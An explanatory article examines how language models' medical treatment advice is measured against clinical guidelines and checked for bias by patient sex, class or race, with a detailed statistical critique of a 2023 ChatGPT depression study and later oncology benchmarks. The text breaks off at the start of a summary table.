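# Bias in language models' treatment recommendations, measured against clinical guidelines

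## What are clinical guidelines, and how is a language model asked for treatment advice?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and anyone can get treatment advice by describing an illness to one. Researchers compare this advice with clinical guidelines, which are evidence-based recommendations that medical bodies publish on how to diagnose or treat a condition. They also present the same illness in different patients, changing only the patient's sex, race, income or housing, and check whether the advice changes.

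KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI tools or chatbots for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. Yam found in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) that some users want help diagnosing themselves or understanding lab results. In a March 2026 KFF poll, 18% of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was that they had no regular health care provider.

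Doctors ask language models too. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 39% of the US physicians surveyed reported using AI for summaries of medical research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024, and 17% reported using it for help with diagnosis. The survey covered AI of any kind, but a tool that summarises standards of care is very likely a language model, and standards of care are largely set out in guidelines.

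### Who writes the guidelines

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) is the UK's best-known producer of clinical guidelines. For each guideline, a NICE committee examines reviews of the research and weighs a treatment's benefits against its harms and cost. The committee must also consider whether a recommendation could widen health inequalities, and whether the criteria for getting a treatment might discriminate against some group. Every step requires judgement, and *Interpreting the evidence and writing the guideline*, a chapter of NICE's manual for these committees, states that "evidence alone cannot determine the content of a recommendation". Most committees reach decisions by informal consensus, without a vote.

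The usual reference for cancer treatment in the United States is the set of guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of 33 cancer centres. Its 63 panels include more than 1,900 clinicians and researchers, according to NCCN's *About Clinical Practice Guidelines*. The panels present their advice mainly as flowcharts that lead from one decision about a patient to the next. Each panel meets once a year, and again in between if an important trial result or drug approval comes out.

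Clinical guidelines also affect which treatments insurers pay for. In *The Room Where It Happens*, a talk for trainee cancer doctors, Freedman-Cass (2025) said that well over 85% of Americans have health plans that use NCCN guidelines. Most of those plans pay for treatments in the NCCN's top two grades. If a US cancer patient follows a chatbot's advice that departs from the guideline, their insurer may therefore not pay for the treatment.

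### How strong is a recommendation?

Guideline authors grade their recommendations to show how strongly they support each one. A widely used method is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Under the basic rule in *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a panel makes a strong recommendation when the good consequences of a treatment clearly outweigh the bad ones, and a conditional (or weak) one when the balance is less clear. If the panel has little certainty in the evidence, it makes a conditional recommendation except in special circumstances.

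NICE bases the same division on what people would choose. A recommendation is strong if the committee believes that the vast majority of practitioners and patients would choose the treatment after seeing the evidence, and weak if it believes that some would and others would not. NICE shows the strength through the verb, telling doctors to "offer" a treatment that has a strong recommendation and "consider" one that has a weak recommendation. A model that changes "consider" to "you should start" overstates the strength of the recommendation, even though it names the right treatment.

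The NCCN's grades combine two things, the level of the evidence and how far the panel agrees:

| Category | Evidence | Agreement in the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High level | Uniform consensus |
| 2A | Lower level | Uniform consensus |
| 2B | Lower level | No uniform consensus, but no major disagreement |
| 3 | Any level | Major disagreement |

*Category of evidence and consensus underlying National Comprehensive Cancer Network guidelines* (2020) found that, of 1,818 recommendations in the 2019 guidelines for common cancers, 7% were category 1 and 87% were category 2A. So a model that departs from an NCCN guideline is usually departing from the consensus of an expert panel, and only occasionally from high-level evidence.

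NCCN (2017) added a second label, which sorts treatments into "preferred", "other recommended" and "useful in certain circumstances", while holding that all of them are appropriate. If a model names an "other recommended" drug, its answer is consistent with the guideline but isn't the panel's first choice, so whoever scores it has to decide beforehand whether to count it as agreement.

### What guidelines leave open

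Depression is a good example because so much of the research on language models uses it. For a new episode of less severe depression, NICE's *Depression in adults* (2022) lists eleven treatments, any of which can be tried first. They include guided self-help (workbooks or online materials with regular support from a trained practitioner), group exercise, several talking therapies, and SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant. The committee ranked them by cost-effectiveness and practicality, and it wants doctors to consider the least intrusive first, but the doctor and patient are supposed to choose together.

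NICE tells doctors not to routinely offer antidepressants as a first treatment for less severe depression unless that is the person's informed preference. A model's answer of "Start an SSRI" is therefore correct only if the patient has heard the options and wants tablets. If the test case doesn't say what the patient wants, a grader can't tell from the guideline whether the answer is correct.

The wording also changes over time. NICE's *Update information* shows that this recommendation was amended in October 2025 to clarify it, and that the antidepressant entries in the treatment tables were changed that December. A researcher who scores a model against "the NICE guideline" needs to state which version, since the model may have learned from text about an older one.

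Guidelines are even harder to apply to patients with several illnesses. NICE writes most of its guidelines for single conditions. *Multimorbidity*, its guideline for people with two or more long-term conditions, warns that the evidence behind single-condition advice often comes from people who have no second condition and take fewer regular medicines. A person with depression, diabetes and heart failure comes under three guidelines, and the right treatment under one can be a poor choice under another.

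For these reasons, guidelines are not binding. NICE tells professionals that "it is not mandatory to apply the recommendations", and they remain responsible for fitting the decision to the person. A doctor who departs from a guideline may have a good reason in the patient's history.

To help with choices like these, medical bodies publish decision aids, which a doctor or patient consults before deciding on care. NICE, for example, has one on managing depression. A chatbot can serve the same purpose, but it writes each answer when asked, whereas experts can check a printed decision aid before any patient sees it.

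### How researchers put a case to a model

Researchers usually test doctors or models with vignettes, which are short written patient cases. The researcher can change one detail of a vignette and keep everything else the same. But a vignette is simpler than a real case, because its writer has already picked out the relevant facts.

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on mental health in *Curbside Chatbots*. One of their cases describes a patient who has had four months of low mood, low energy and poor concentration and is struggling at work. A question follows the case, such as "What would you recommend for this patient?" The case and question together make up the prompt, the text that the researcher sends to the model. The team wrote each of 19 cases in three voices (a doctor's notes, a worried relative, and the patient typing in a hurry) and paired each version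 with each of five questions, which gave 285 prompts. They sent every prompt three times to each of 41 models and collected 35,055 answers.

Small differences in how a question is worded can affect a model's answer. Flathers and colleagues asked whether there were "any medications you would recommend" so that the model could answer "no". They reasoned that asking which medications it would recommend would have pushed it towards naming one.

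The researcher also has to choose between free text and fixed options. With fixed options, the model picks from a list or rates the items on it, and scoring is simple counting. Free text is closer to real use, since few patients send a chatbot a list of treatments to choose from. But it is much more work to score, because it involves reading each answer and deciding what it recommends. Flathers and colleagues used another language model for this and had human coders check a sample of 300 answers.

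They also asked 29 of the models to rate fixed lists of treatments (139 drugs, for instance) for the same cases on a seven-point scale. The models mostly recommended treatments they rated well. But when the question was about one type of treatment, such as drugs or procedures, the models more often recommended options they had rated below zero as a first choice, though usually with conditions. A good result on a multiple-choice test is therefore weaker evidence about a model's behaviour in conversation than it looks.

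### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Flathers and colleagues sent each prompt three times because a language model can give different answers to the same question. It builds an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. The model uses the chosen token, along with the text before it, to compute the next probabilities, so one early draw can change the rest of the answer.

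A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours more likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model is about to name a treatment, and at a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 60% for therapy, 30% for an antidepressant and 10% for exercise. At a temperature of 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at a temperature of 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

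The software generates its random draws from a starting number called the seed. The same seed gives the same draws, so a researcher who reuses it can in principle get the same answer again. This does not always work in practice, because tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change the outcome of a close choice, and some commercial services do not let users set a seed.

The model behind a name can change too. Flathers and colleagues could tie only five of their 41 models to a dated version. They requested the others by names or version labels, and the developer can switch some of these to a newer model without notice.

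### Two yardsticks

A researcher might invent a patient, a 40-year-old man who has had two months of low mood and broken sleep. His symptoms are mild enough that he is still at work. He has never had treatment and does not want tablets. The researcher sends the case to a model twice, once saying that the man owns his house and once saying that he lives in a homeless shelter.

One yardstick is concordance, the agreement between a recommendation and what the guideline recommends for that patient. The other is equal treatment of patient groups. If the model recommends an antidepressant in both versions, it has treated the two men alike and failed on concordance, since neither wants one. Now suppose it recommends individual therapy for the homeowner and guided self-help for the man in the shelter. Both treatments are in NICE's table, so concordance is perfect, and yet one man gets a therapist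 and the other mostly a workbook. A model can pass either test and fail the other. (A single pair of answers would not prove much in any case, because sampling alone could have produced the difference.)

Equal treatment doesn't always mean identical advice. NICE recommends that doctors see people aged 18 to 25 one week after they start an antidepressant, and other adults usually after two weeks, so a model that ignored the patient's age here would be making a mistake. But housing gives no obvious medical reason to send one of the two men to a therapist and the other to a workbook.

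There is reason to doubt that language models treat patients equally. Their training text includes a great deal of medical writing, much of it from health systems where researchers have documented unequal care for patients with the same complaint. The treatment of pain is a well-known example. A model that learns to predict this text can also learn the inequality in it. But developers train their models further to avoid discriminatory answers, so researchers have to run experiments to find out how a given model behaves. Flathers and colleagues summarize earlier experiments in which models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health services at different rates depending on patients' demographic group and social position.

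## Was ChatGPT's advice on depression unbiased and closer to the guidelines than doctors' choices?

Levkovich and Elyoseph (2023), in *Identifying depression and its determinants upon initiating treatment*, reported that ChatGPT followed depression guidelines better than family doctors did, and without the doctors' bias by sex and social class. BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, announced in October 2023 that ChatGPT "may be better than a doctor at following recognised treatment standards". *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health*, a review from May 2026, still cites the finding as evidence that the models' advice is in line with guidelines.

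Levkovich and Elyoseph tested the June 2023 versions of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (2026) compared the much newer GPT-5.1 with 108 clinicians, but on assessing symptoms, not choosing treatment. The 2023 results therefore don't show what a current chatbot would recommend for depression. But the study measured both concordance and equal treatment in one small experiment, and its figures are complete enough to check.

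### The doctors and the chatbot

The vignettes and the doctors' answers came from an older survey. For *General Practitioners' Choices and Their Determinants When Starting Treatment for Major Depression*, Dumesnil, Cortaredona and colleagues (2012) interviewed 1,249 French family doctors by telephone in the last three months of 2011. Each doctor heard one of eight versions of a vignette about a patient diagnosed with major depression who had been sad, sleeping badly and eating little for three weeks. The patient was a man or a woman, a blue-collar or a white-collar worker, and mildly or severely depressed. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so any difference between doctors' answers about men and women was due to either the patient's sex or chance.

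Levkovich and Elyoseph gave each of the eight vignettes to each model ten times, for 80 answers per model. They asked what a primary care physician should suggest and offered five options: watchful waiting (following the patient without treatment for now), psychotherapy, drugs, psychotherapy with drugs, or none of these. A model that chose drugs then had to pick the type.

| Choice | French doctors | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-4 |
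|---|---|---|---|
| Mild: psychotherapy alone | 4.3% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Severe: psychotherapy and drugs | 44.4% | 72% | 100% |
| Severe: psychotherapy alone | about 3% | 28% | 0% |
| Severe: drugs alone | 40% | 0% | 0% |

For mild depression, 48.3% of the doctors chose drugs alone and another 32.5% chose drugs with psychotherapy. The gap between them and the models is enormous, and no statistical quibble will remove it. (There is one to make. The significance tests count all 1,249 doctors on each side of the severity split, although only about half of them heard each kind of case. Correcting this changes the results very little.)

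The models and the doctors also chose different drugs. When recommending medication, ChatGPT-3.5 chose antidepressants alone 74% of the time and ChatGPT-4 68% of the time. In the remaining cases, the models added an anti-anxiety drug or a sleeping pill. Levkovich and Elyoseph reported that among doctors who would prescribe something, 67.4% chose this combination and 17.7% chose antidepressants alone. Another 14.0% chose anti-anxiety drugs or sleeping pills without an antidepressant, which neither model ever did.

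Those percentages for doctors cover only severe cases. In a report on the same survey for the French government, *La prise en charge de la dépression en médecine générale de ville* (2012), Dumesnil, Cortaredona and colleagues split the drug choices by severity, and for mild depression the share choosing the mixture was 49.4%. The comparison with ChatGPT is still fair, since nearly all the models' drug recommendations were for severe cases. But the models made the same mistake as the doctors. French guidelines allow a tranquilliser or sleeping pill alongside an antidepressant for a short time if the patient has marked anxiety, agitation or insomnia, and according to Dumesnil and colleagues the vignettes described no such symptoms. By that standard, between a quarter and a third of ChatGPT's drug recommendations included a drug the patient had no clear need for.

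The 2023 article also contains two errors, which BMJ Group repeated in its press release. It describes 72.9% of the doctors as female, when 72.9% of those surveyed were male. Its results section states that ChatGPT recommended the mixture of drugs "more frequently" than the doctors, although ChatGPT's rates were 26% and 32% and the doctors' was 67.4%. Anyone who relied on the press release got this comparison backwards.

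### What doctors do and what doctors should do

The interviewers asked the doctors what they do ("Que faites-vous ?"), whereas Levkovich and Elyoseph asked ChatGPT what a doctor *should* suggest. The difference matters particularly in a country where many patients had to pay for psychotherapy themselves.

Doctors had a higher opinion of psychotherapy than their treatment choices suggest. In the survey by Dumesnil and colleagues, 71.2% agreed that psychotherapy alone is effective for mild to moderate depression. But 90.9% called the lack of reimbursement for psychologists and psychotherapists a barrier to referral, and 78.6% complained of long waits for psychiatrists. A doctor who considers psychotherapy effective may still prescribe medication if the patient can't afford a therapist. The question given to ChatGPT included no information about cost or waiting times.

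Some evidence counts against this explanation. Dumesnil and colleagues found that doctors who saw more barriers to psychotherapy were no less likely to recommend it alongside an antidepressant, and the number of psychiatrists nearby made no difference either. But nine in ten doctors agreed that cost was a barrier, which left few others to compare them with. Asking the doctors what a colleague should do would have settled the question.

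Unlike ChatGPT, doctors could also choose to support the patient themselves, by listening and advising over several visits. In mild cases, 60% would have done so. About one in ten doctors, counting both severities, offered only this. Part of the difference between the doctors' choices and ChatGPT's therefore comes from the options each was given.

### How biased were the doctors?

Dumesnil and colleagues found that doctors were less likely to choose an antidepressant for a woman than for a man, with an odds ratio of 0.75. Their tables imply rates of about 63% for women and 70% for men. Among the doctors who chose an antidepressant, about 54% added psychotherapy for a white-collar worker and 42% for a blue-collar worker.

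The evidence for a difference by sex is weak. The ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 0.98, just short of 1, which would mean no difference. In the government report, Dumesnil and colleagues found the difference only in mild cases, where it was significant only at the 10% level. The difference by occupation is better supported. It also fits the doctors' stated opinions, since 59.2% of them thought psychotherapy suited highly educated patients better than others.

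Both differences may have causes other than prejudice. Dumesnil and colleagues suggested that doctors may have been considering men's higher risk of suicide, and that the cost of therapy may explain why fewer manual workers got a referral.

### How unbiased was ChatGPT?

Levkovich and Elyoseph found no significant difference in ChatGPT's treatment choices by the patient's sex (*p* = 0.25 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 0.82 for ChatGPT-4) or occupation (*p* = 0.49 and 0.82). A p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least as large as the observed one if the model treats both groups alike. A high p-value therefore means that the data are compatible with equal treatment, but they can also be compatible with very unequal treatment.

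The article doesn't give the counts behind these p-values, but they can be worked out from its other figures. ChatGPT-3.5's percentages fit 31 recommendations of medication, 29 of them for severe cases, among its 80 answers, and all 31 included an antidepressant. Forty answers were about men and forty about women. In the standard chi-square test, only an 18–13 split of the 31 recommendations gives a p-value of 0.25. So ChatGPT-3.5 recommended an antidepressant in 45% of its answers about one sex and 32.5% of its answers about the other, though the p-value doesn't show which sex got more. This gap of 12.5 percentage points is larger than the gap of about 7 points that Levkovich and Elyoseph call a bias in doctors.

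Chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 34 points in one direction to 9 in the other, so the gap doesn't show that ChatGPT-3.5 was biased. But it is a strange result to report as showing that the model was unbiased.

The evidence supports the claim better on the doctors' other difference. In the severe cases, both models included psychotherapy in every answer, for blue-collar workers as well as others.

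The experiment was simply too small to find anything but a huge gap. The severe cases left the most room for one, because ChatGPT-3.5 added medication in 72% of them and not in the rest. Twenty of those answers were about men and twenty about women, so the standard error of the difference between the sexes is

√(0.72 × 0.28 × (1/20 + 1/20)) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points. For a test at the usual 5% level to find a true gap four times out of five, the gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors wide. Here that comes to roughly 40 points, for example medication for 92% of men and 52% of women. If the true gap were 12 points, as large as the doctors' difference by occupation, this test would find it about one time in seven. Finding it reliably would take some 220 answers about each sex.

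Levkovich and Elyoseph's test was even weaker. Their p-values are consistent with a comparison of all 80 answers, half of which came from mild cases where the advice hardly changed. For a significant result, the 31 recommendations would have had to split 20 to 11 or more unevenly. If the sexes had differed only in the severe cases, that split would have meant a gap of 45 percentage points in those cases.

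The survey had hundreds of doctors on each side of every comparison. By the same arithmetic, and ignoring the survey's weighting, it could reliably detect gaps of about 8 points in antidepressants and 10 points in added psychotherapy. Because the ChatGPT test could reliably detect only gaps of 40 points or more, the results are likely to show bias in doctors but not in ChatGPT even if the two behave identically.

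The 80 answers may provide less information than 80 independent answers would. According to the article, the researchers repeated each vignette "10 times per chat". If this means that all ten repeats took place in one conversation, the model's input for each repeat included its earlier answers, which it could have copied.

To show that a model treats two groups alike, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the gap between the groups is smaller than a margin they fixed in advance. They also need to know the model's instability floor, which is how often it changes its answer when the prompt stays the same.

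The evidence for the claim is stronger for ChatGPT-4. It gave the same answer to all 40 severe vignettes and to 39 of the 40 mild ones, which leaves little room for a difference. Even twenty identical answers out of twenty are compatible with a true rate as low as 86%, so a gap of up to about 14 points could have gone unnoticed in the severe cases, but not one close to 40.

That conclusion holds for these eight texts, which describe essentially the same patient at two levels of severity. ChatGPT-4 gave a consistent answer at each level, and bias is more likely to affect the choice when the options are close. The five options would also hide any difference in the kind of therapy recommended, since individual and group therapy both count as "psychotherapy".

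Other cases and other patient groups can give different results. In *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health*, Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues (2025) had models estimate quality of life for patients with eating disorders. The models gave lower estimates of mental wellbeing for men, a pattern not supported by data from real patients. The French vignettes also didn't mention race, which *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) examined in four models.

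### Which guidelines did ChatGPT follow?

Levkovich and Elyoseph compared ChatGPT's answers with the doctors' answers rather than scoring them against a guideline. In the discussion, they then argued that ChatGPT's answers were "in line with the accepted guidelines", citing two review articles on depression in primary care, one from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2019) and one from the *Singapore Medical Journal* (2017). A review article can summarise guidelines well enough, but it isn't a guideline and doesn't include a list of acceptable answers to score against.

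The paper's introduction cites guidelines that recommend treating depression in steps, starting with education about the illness and careful observation for less severe cases and moving to psychotherapy and drugs for moderate to severe ones. On that description, the right first step for a mildly depressed patient would often be watchful waiting. ChatGPT recommended psychotherapy almost every time, which is one step too far. In the survey, 13.9% of the doctors chose watchful waiting for the mild case.

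ChatGPT's advice fits French guidelines better. According to Dumesnil and colleagues, these recommend starting with psychotherapy for mild to moderate depression and combining psychotherapy with antidepressants for moderate to severe depression. ChatGPT-4's advice matched both recommendations almost perfectly. ChatGPT-3.5 left out medication in 28% of the severe cases, which Levkovich and Elyoseph write does not appear compatible with accepted guidelines. They call for more research before anyone uses such tools in the clinic.

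The comparison changes again under the current NICE guideline. The 2023 article cites the 2009 version, which NICE had replaced a year before the experiment. For mild depression, ChatGPT still followed the guideline more closely than the French doctors, nearly half of whom chose drugs alone, against NICE's advice. It is hard to tell how much more closely, because Levkovich and Elyoseph didn't include guided self-help, NICE's first suggestion, among the options, and "psychotherapy" could mean any of several treatments further down NICE's table.

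For severe depression, ChatGPT's lead over the doctors mostly disappears. NICE groups moderate and severe depression together and lists ten first treatments for them. Individual cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on habits of thought and behaviour, combined with an antidepressant is first on the list, but either treatment alone is also included. Doctors who prescribed only an antidepressant therefore followed the guideline, while those who prescribed only a tranquilliser or sleeping pill did not. ChatGPT-3.5 may also have followed it in the 28% of answers that its testers counted as errors.

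The claim that ChatGPT's advice was closer to the guidelines than doctors' choices holds for mild depression, where a large share of the doctors' choices go against both the French guidelines and NICE's. For severe depression, whether it holds depends on which guideline is used.

Levkovich and Elyoseph list further limitations. They tested two versions of ChatGPT at one point in time and compared them with doctors from a single country. The vignettes describe a first visit, without the history that a family doctor would know, and some may give too little detail about how long the symptoms lasted to justify the diagnosis. Doctors may also act differently with a patient in the room than they tell an interviewer they would. Whether psychotherapy is a sensible recommendation can depend on what the patient wants, can pay for and can fit around work.

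### Two later studies of mental health treatment

In *Evaluating Diagnostic Accuracy and Treatment Efficacy in Mental Health*, Levkovich (2025) tested ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Claude and Gemini on six vignettes covering depression with and without suicidal thoughts, early and chronic schizophrenia, social phobia and post-traumatic stress disorder. She compared their answers with those of 1,536 Australian family doctors, psychiatrists and psychologists in earlier surveys. This time the models judged each of a long list of treatments separately instead of choosing one, and they approved of nearly all of them.

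For depression without suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT-4 endorsed antidepressants in 100% of runs, compared with 80% of the family doctors and psychiatrists and 59% of the psychologists. It also endorsed seeing a counsellor, psychotherapy, relaxation courses and giving up alcohol every time. In 2023, ChatGPT had recommended psychotherapy without drugs for nearly every mild case. The two results don't directly contradict each other because the vignettes differ, but the format must account for much of the change. It allowed ChatGPT-4 to endorse every treatment, so its endorsements are little guide to which treatment it would put first.

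Levkovich ran 480 tests with a patient called John and 480 with a patient called Mary to look for differences by sex, but the article reports no comparison between them. The experiment therefore adds no evidence about bias, although it was larger than the one in 2023.

In *Clinical decision support for bipolar depression using large language models*, Perlis, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) studied the harder problem of which drug to try next for a depressive episode in bipolar disorder, in which periods of depression alternate with periods of abnormally high mood. They generated 50 vignettes from patterns in hospital records, including other illnesses and past medication, and asked three specialists to name the five best and five worst next drugs for each. They then gave each vignette 20 times to GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model behind ChatGPT-4. In one of two conditions, the prompt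 included an excerpt from the US Veterans Administration's 2023 guideline.

When given the guideline text, the model's first choice matched the specialists' first choice in 50.8% of its 1,000 answers. Without the text, it matched in 23.4%, about the same as a group of 27 clinicians who treat bipolar disorder (23.1%). Providing the relevant pages made a large difference here, even though a model's training data may well include the guideline.

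The guideline text did less to prevent bad advice. Perlis and colleagues found at least one drug that a specialist had called a poor choice in 12.0% of the lists the model made with the text and 10.8% of those it made without it, though all 32 lists with two such drugs came from the model without the text. Just under a quarter of the clinicians' lists included a poor choice. The specialists also disagreed a good deal, with agreement between 0.10 and 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model therefore can't score very high against their choices, and a mismatch isn't always an error.

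Each vignette had four versions, with a Black or white man or woman as the patient. Perlis and colleagues write in their abstract that the results "were not meaningfully different" when they changed gender or race. In the results section, however, the model with the guideline text matched the specialists' first choice for 53.2% of the white men and 48.4% of the Black women. This difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.03). They say it may be a false positive, since nothing in the guideline text would obviously cause it.

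The gap is quite possibly a false alarm. It is a difference of 12 answers, out of 250 for each group. The researchers ran every version of a vignette five times at a temperature of zero, so two or three of the 50 vignettes could have produced the whole difference. The errors also don't all disadvantage the same group. The model's lists included a poor choice for 13.2% of the white men and 10.4% of the Black women.

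## How is agreement with a guideline scored, and how often do models agree?

The NCCN guidelines set out the acceptable treatments for each type and stage of cancer. Levkovich and Elyoseph had no comparable list for scoring ChatGPT's answers. Chen, Kann and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to score a chatbot against the NCCN guidelines in *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information*.

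The researchers wrote four differently worded questions about each of 26 diagnoses of breast, prostate and lung cancer, some of which included the extent of the disease. They put the resulting 104 prompts to a March 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5. They used the 2021 guidelines because the model's training data ended in September 2021.

Three oncologists from a team of four then scored every answer on five points. They counted the treatments it recommended and how many of these were in the guideline. If only some were, they counted how many were correct in every detail. They also counted the treatments ChatGPT had made up and checked whether any of those had since entered the guideline. The majority decided each of the 520 scores unless all three disagreed, in which case the fourth oncologist decided it.

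ChatGPT recommended at least one treatment in 102 answers, and all 102 included a treatment from the guideline. But 35 (34.3%) also included at least one treatment the guideline did not recommend for that cancer. Thirteen answers contained a made-up treatment, and none of these treatments had entered the guideline by 2023. When the question ended "according to NCCN", 19 of 26 answers agreed with the guideline completely, compared with 15 of 26 when the question asked "How do you treat" the same cancers.

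So ChatGPT's concordance was 100% if an answer needed one correct treatment and about 66% if every treatment had to be correct. (In their discussion, Chen, Kann and colleagues write that a third of the *treatments* departed from the guideline. The third is a share of answers, and the share of treatments was probably lower, since each of those answers also contained correct ones.)

### One answer, three scores

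Suppose a woman has severe depression and was once dependent on diazepam, a tranquilliser. The guideline recommends an antidepressant with CBT. A model recommends sertraline (an SSRI antidepressant), CBT, and diazepam at night to help her sleep. The sertraline and CBT match the guideline, but the diazepam could bring back her dependence.

One way to score this answer is to check whether it includes the recommended treatment. It does, so it gets 1 out of 1. A stricter rule requires every treatment in the answer to be acceptable, and under that rule it gets 0.

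A third method gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the model's treatments that the guideline recommends, here 2/3. Recall is the share of the guideline's treatments that the model named, here 2/2. Researchers often combine them into a single number called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × ⅔ × 1 / (⅔ + 1) = 0.8.

None of the three scores depends on how dangerous the extra treatment is. If the model had suggested a relaxation class instead of diazepam, and the guideline didn't list one, the scores would still be 1, 0 and 0.8.

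In *Capacity of ChatGPT to Identify Guideline-Based Treatments for Advanced Solid Tumors*, Schulte (2023) also used a ratio. He compared the drugs ChatGPT listed for 51 diagnoses of advanced cancer with those in the NCCN guidelines.

### Fixed options

In *MedGUIDE*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a multiple-choice test from 55 NCCN decision trees for 17 types of cancer. A decision tree branches at each relevant fact about the patient, and every route ends in a "leaf" that names the next step in care. The team used GPT-4o to list every route through each tree and checked the routes by hand. Fourteen models then wrote fictional patient cases to fit the routes. Each question asks for the patient's next step, and the options are the leaves of the tree on which the case is based.

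This produced 16,000 questions, of which 7,747 passed a quality filter. The filter used language models, including one the team had trained on 500 questions rated by six "medical experts". The paper's appendix lists the six as a third-year medical student and five people in biology, genetics and epidemiology.

Fixed options make the test easier because the model only has to recognise the right answer. It also can't add a bad treatment to a good one, which was ChatGPT's most common mistake in 2023. Some MedGUIDE questions give the answer away, including both of the examples that Li and colleagues print. In one, the team plans to start arsenic trioxide as consolidation therapy, and the question is what the consolidation therapy should be. In the other, the question is whether to consider irradiating the whole lung, and the correct option is to consider it. GPT-4.1 still got that one wrong.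 If many of the questions are like this, the scores are too high.

### Following the decision tree

A model can reach the right treatment for the wrong reasons, so some researchers also score the steps it took. In *CancerGUIDE*, Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025) had 13 oncologists read the records of 121 real patients with non-small cell lung cancer, the most common kind, and note every step of each patient's path through the NCCN decision tree. The models did the same from the same records. One score, path overlap, is roughly the share of steps that the two paths have in common. The other, treatment match, is whether both paths end at the same treatment.

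Comparing routes is harder when the model describes its steps in its own words. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, used a second model to rate how well each step in the answer matches each step in the guideline's route, on a scale they convert to run from 0 to 1. A program then lines up the two routes in order, at the lowest total cost. If *C* is the rating for a pair of steps, the pair costs 1 − *C*, and the score is the average over all *K* pairs:

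pathway cost = (1/*K*) × Σ(1 − *C*).

Suppose the guideline's pathway checks the stage of the cancer, then a genetic mutation, then past treatment. A model matches the first and last steps perfectly but skips the mutation. The program then pairs the skipped step with one of the model's two steps, and that pair scores 1 if the steps have nothing in common. The other two pairs score 0, so the pathway cost is 1 out of 3, or 33%.

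A model that takes a better route through a guideline doesn't always reach the right decision more often. Of the 16 models that Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 had the lowest pathway cost (28.4%), but ten others reached the right final decision more often. A weakness of the reference routes is that they depend on GPT-5.2, which the team used to turn 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines into trees and to write the cases. A decision therefore counts as right if it matches GPT-5.2's reading of the guideline. In a quality check covering 500 of the guidelines, the team judged fewer than 1% of the cases to be faulty.

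### Panels and rubrics

Expert panels can judge free text and notice when an extra treatment is dangerous, but they are slow and expensive. The oncologists in CancerGUIDE averaged 46.5 minutes per record at $500 an hour, or nearly $400 per patient.

Experts also disagree on how to score answers. In the ChatGPT study, all three oncologists gave the same score in only 61.9% of the 520 cases. They disagreed mostly because answers were unclear, for example about which treatments to combine. A majority vote hides this disagreement by producing one score per question. In *Evaluating the Concordance Between ChatGPT and Multidisciplinary Teams*, four oncologists rated ChatGPT's plans for 91 breast cancer patients in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Their average ratings were nearly the same, from 3.22 to 3.40, but their agreement on individual patients was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect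 agreement.

A rubric reduces disagreement by splitting the judgement into smaller questions, each worth a set number of points. The five criteria on which oncologists scored ChatGPT are a simple rubric. For the patient with depression, a rubric might give one point for the antidepressant and one for CBT, and subtract two for the tranquilliser. The answer would then score 0 out of 2, but it would score 1 if the penalty were one point, so the result depends largely on the penalty the rubric's writer chooses.

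### A second model as judge

Researchers usually use another language model to score free-text answers when there are thousands of them. The largest such test is CPGBench, which Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guideline documents, which came from nine countries and regions and two international organisations. For each recommendation, the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation in which a clinician gives a patient that advice.

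The team used each conversation in two tests. In the detection test, a model reads the whole conversation and has to identify any clinical recommendations in it and name the guidelines they come from. In the adherence test, the conversation stops just before the clinician gives the advice, and the model writes the next reply. GPT-4o then scores the reply 1 if it contains the recommendation and 0 if it doesn't.

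This is the most lenient rule from the depression example, since a reply that also recommends something harmful still gets 1. It can also be harsh, because a model that sensibly asks the patient another question before giving advice gets 0.

The judge also has to decide what counts as a match. One guideline recommends the drug tebentafusp for advanced melanoma of the eye. GPT-4o told the patient that newer treatments such as immunotherapy might be an option, and the judge accepted this as a match because tebentafusp is an immunotherapy.

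Tan and colleagues had clinicians and medical postgraduates check a sample of the judge's decisions, and they report "substantial" agreement of 0.70 on the same 0-to-1 scale. But this figure excludes the replies that the human raters scored as partial matches, about 44% of the sample. The judge had no middle score, so it scored 43% of these replies as 1 and the rest as 0. By the human scores, about 40% of the replies in the sample followed the guideline if only full matches count, and more than 80% did if partial matches count too. The adherence rates from CPGBench therefore depend heavily on how the judge scored partial matches.

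### How often models agree

| Test | What the model had to do | Best score | Model |
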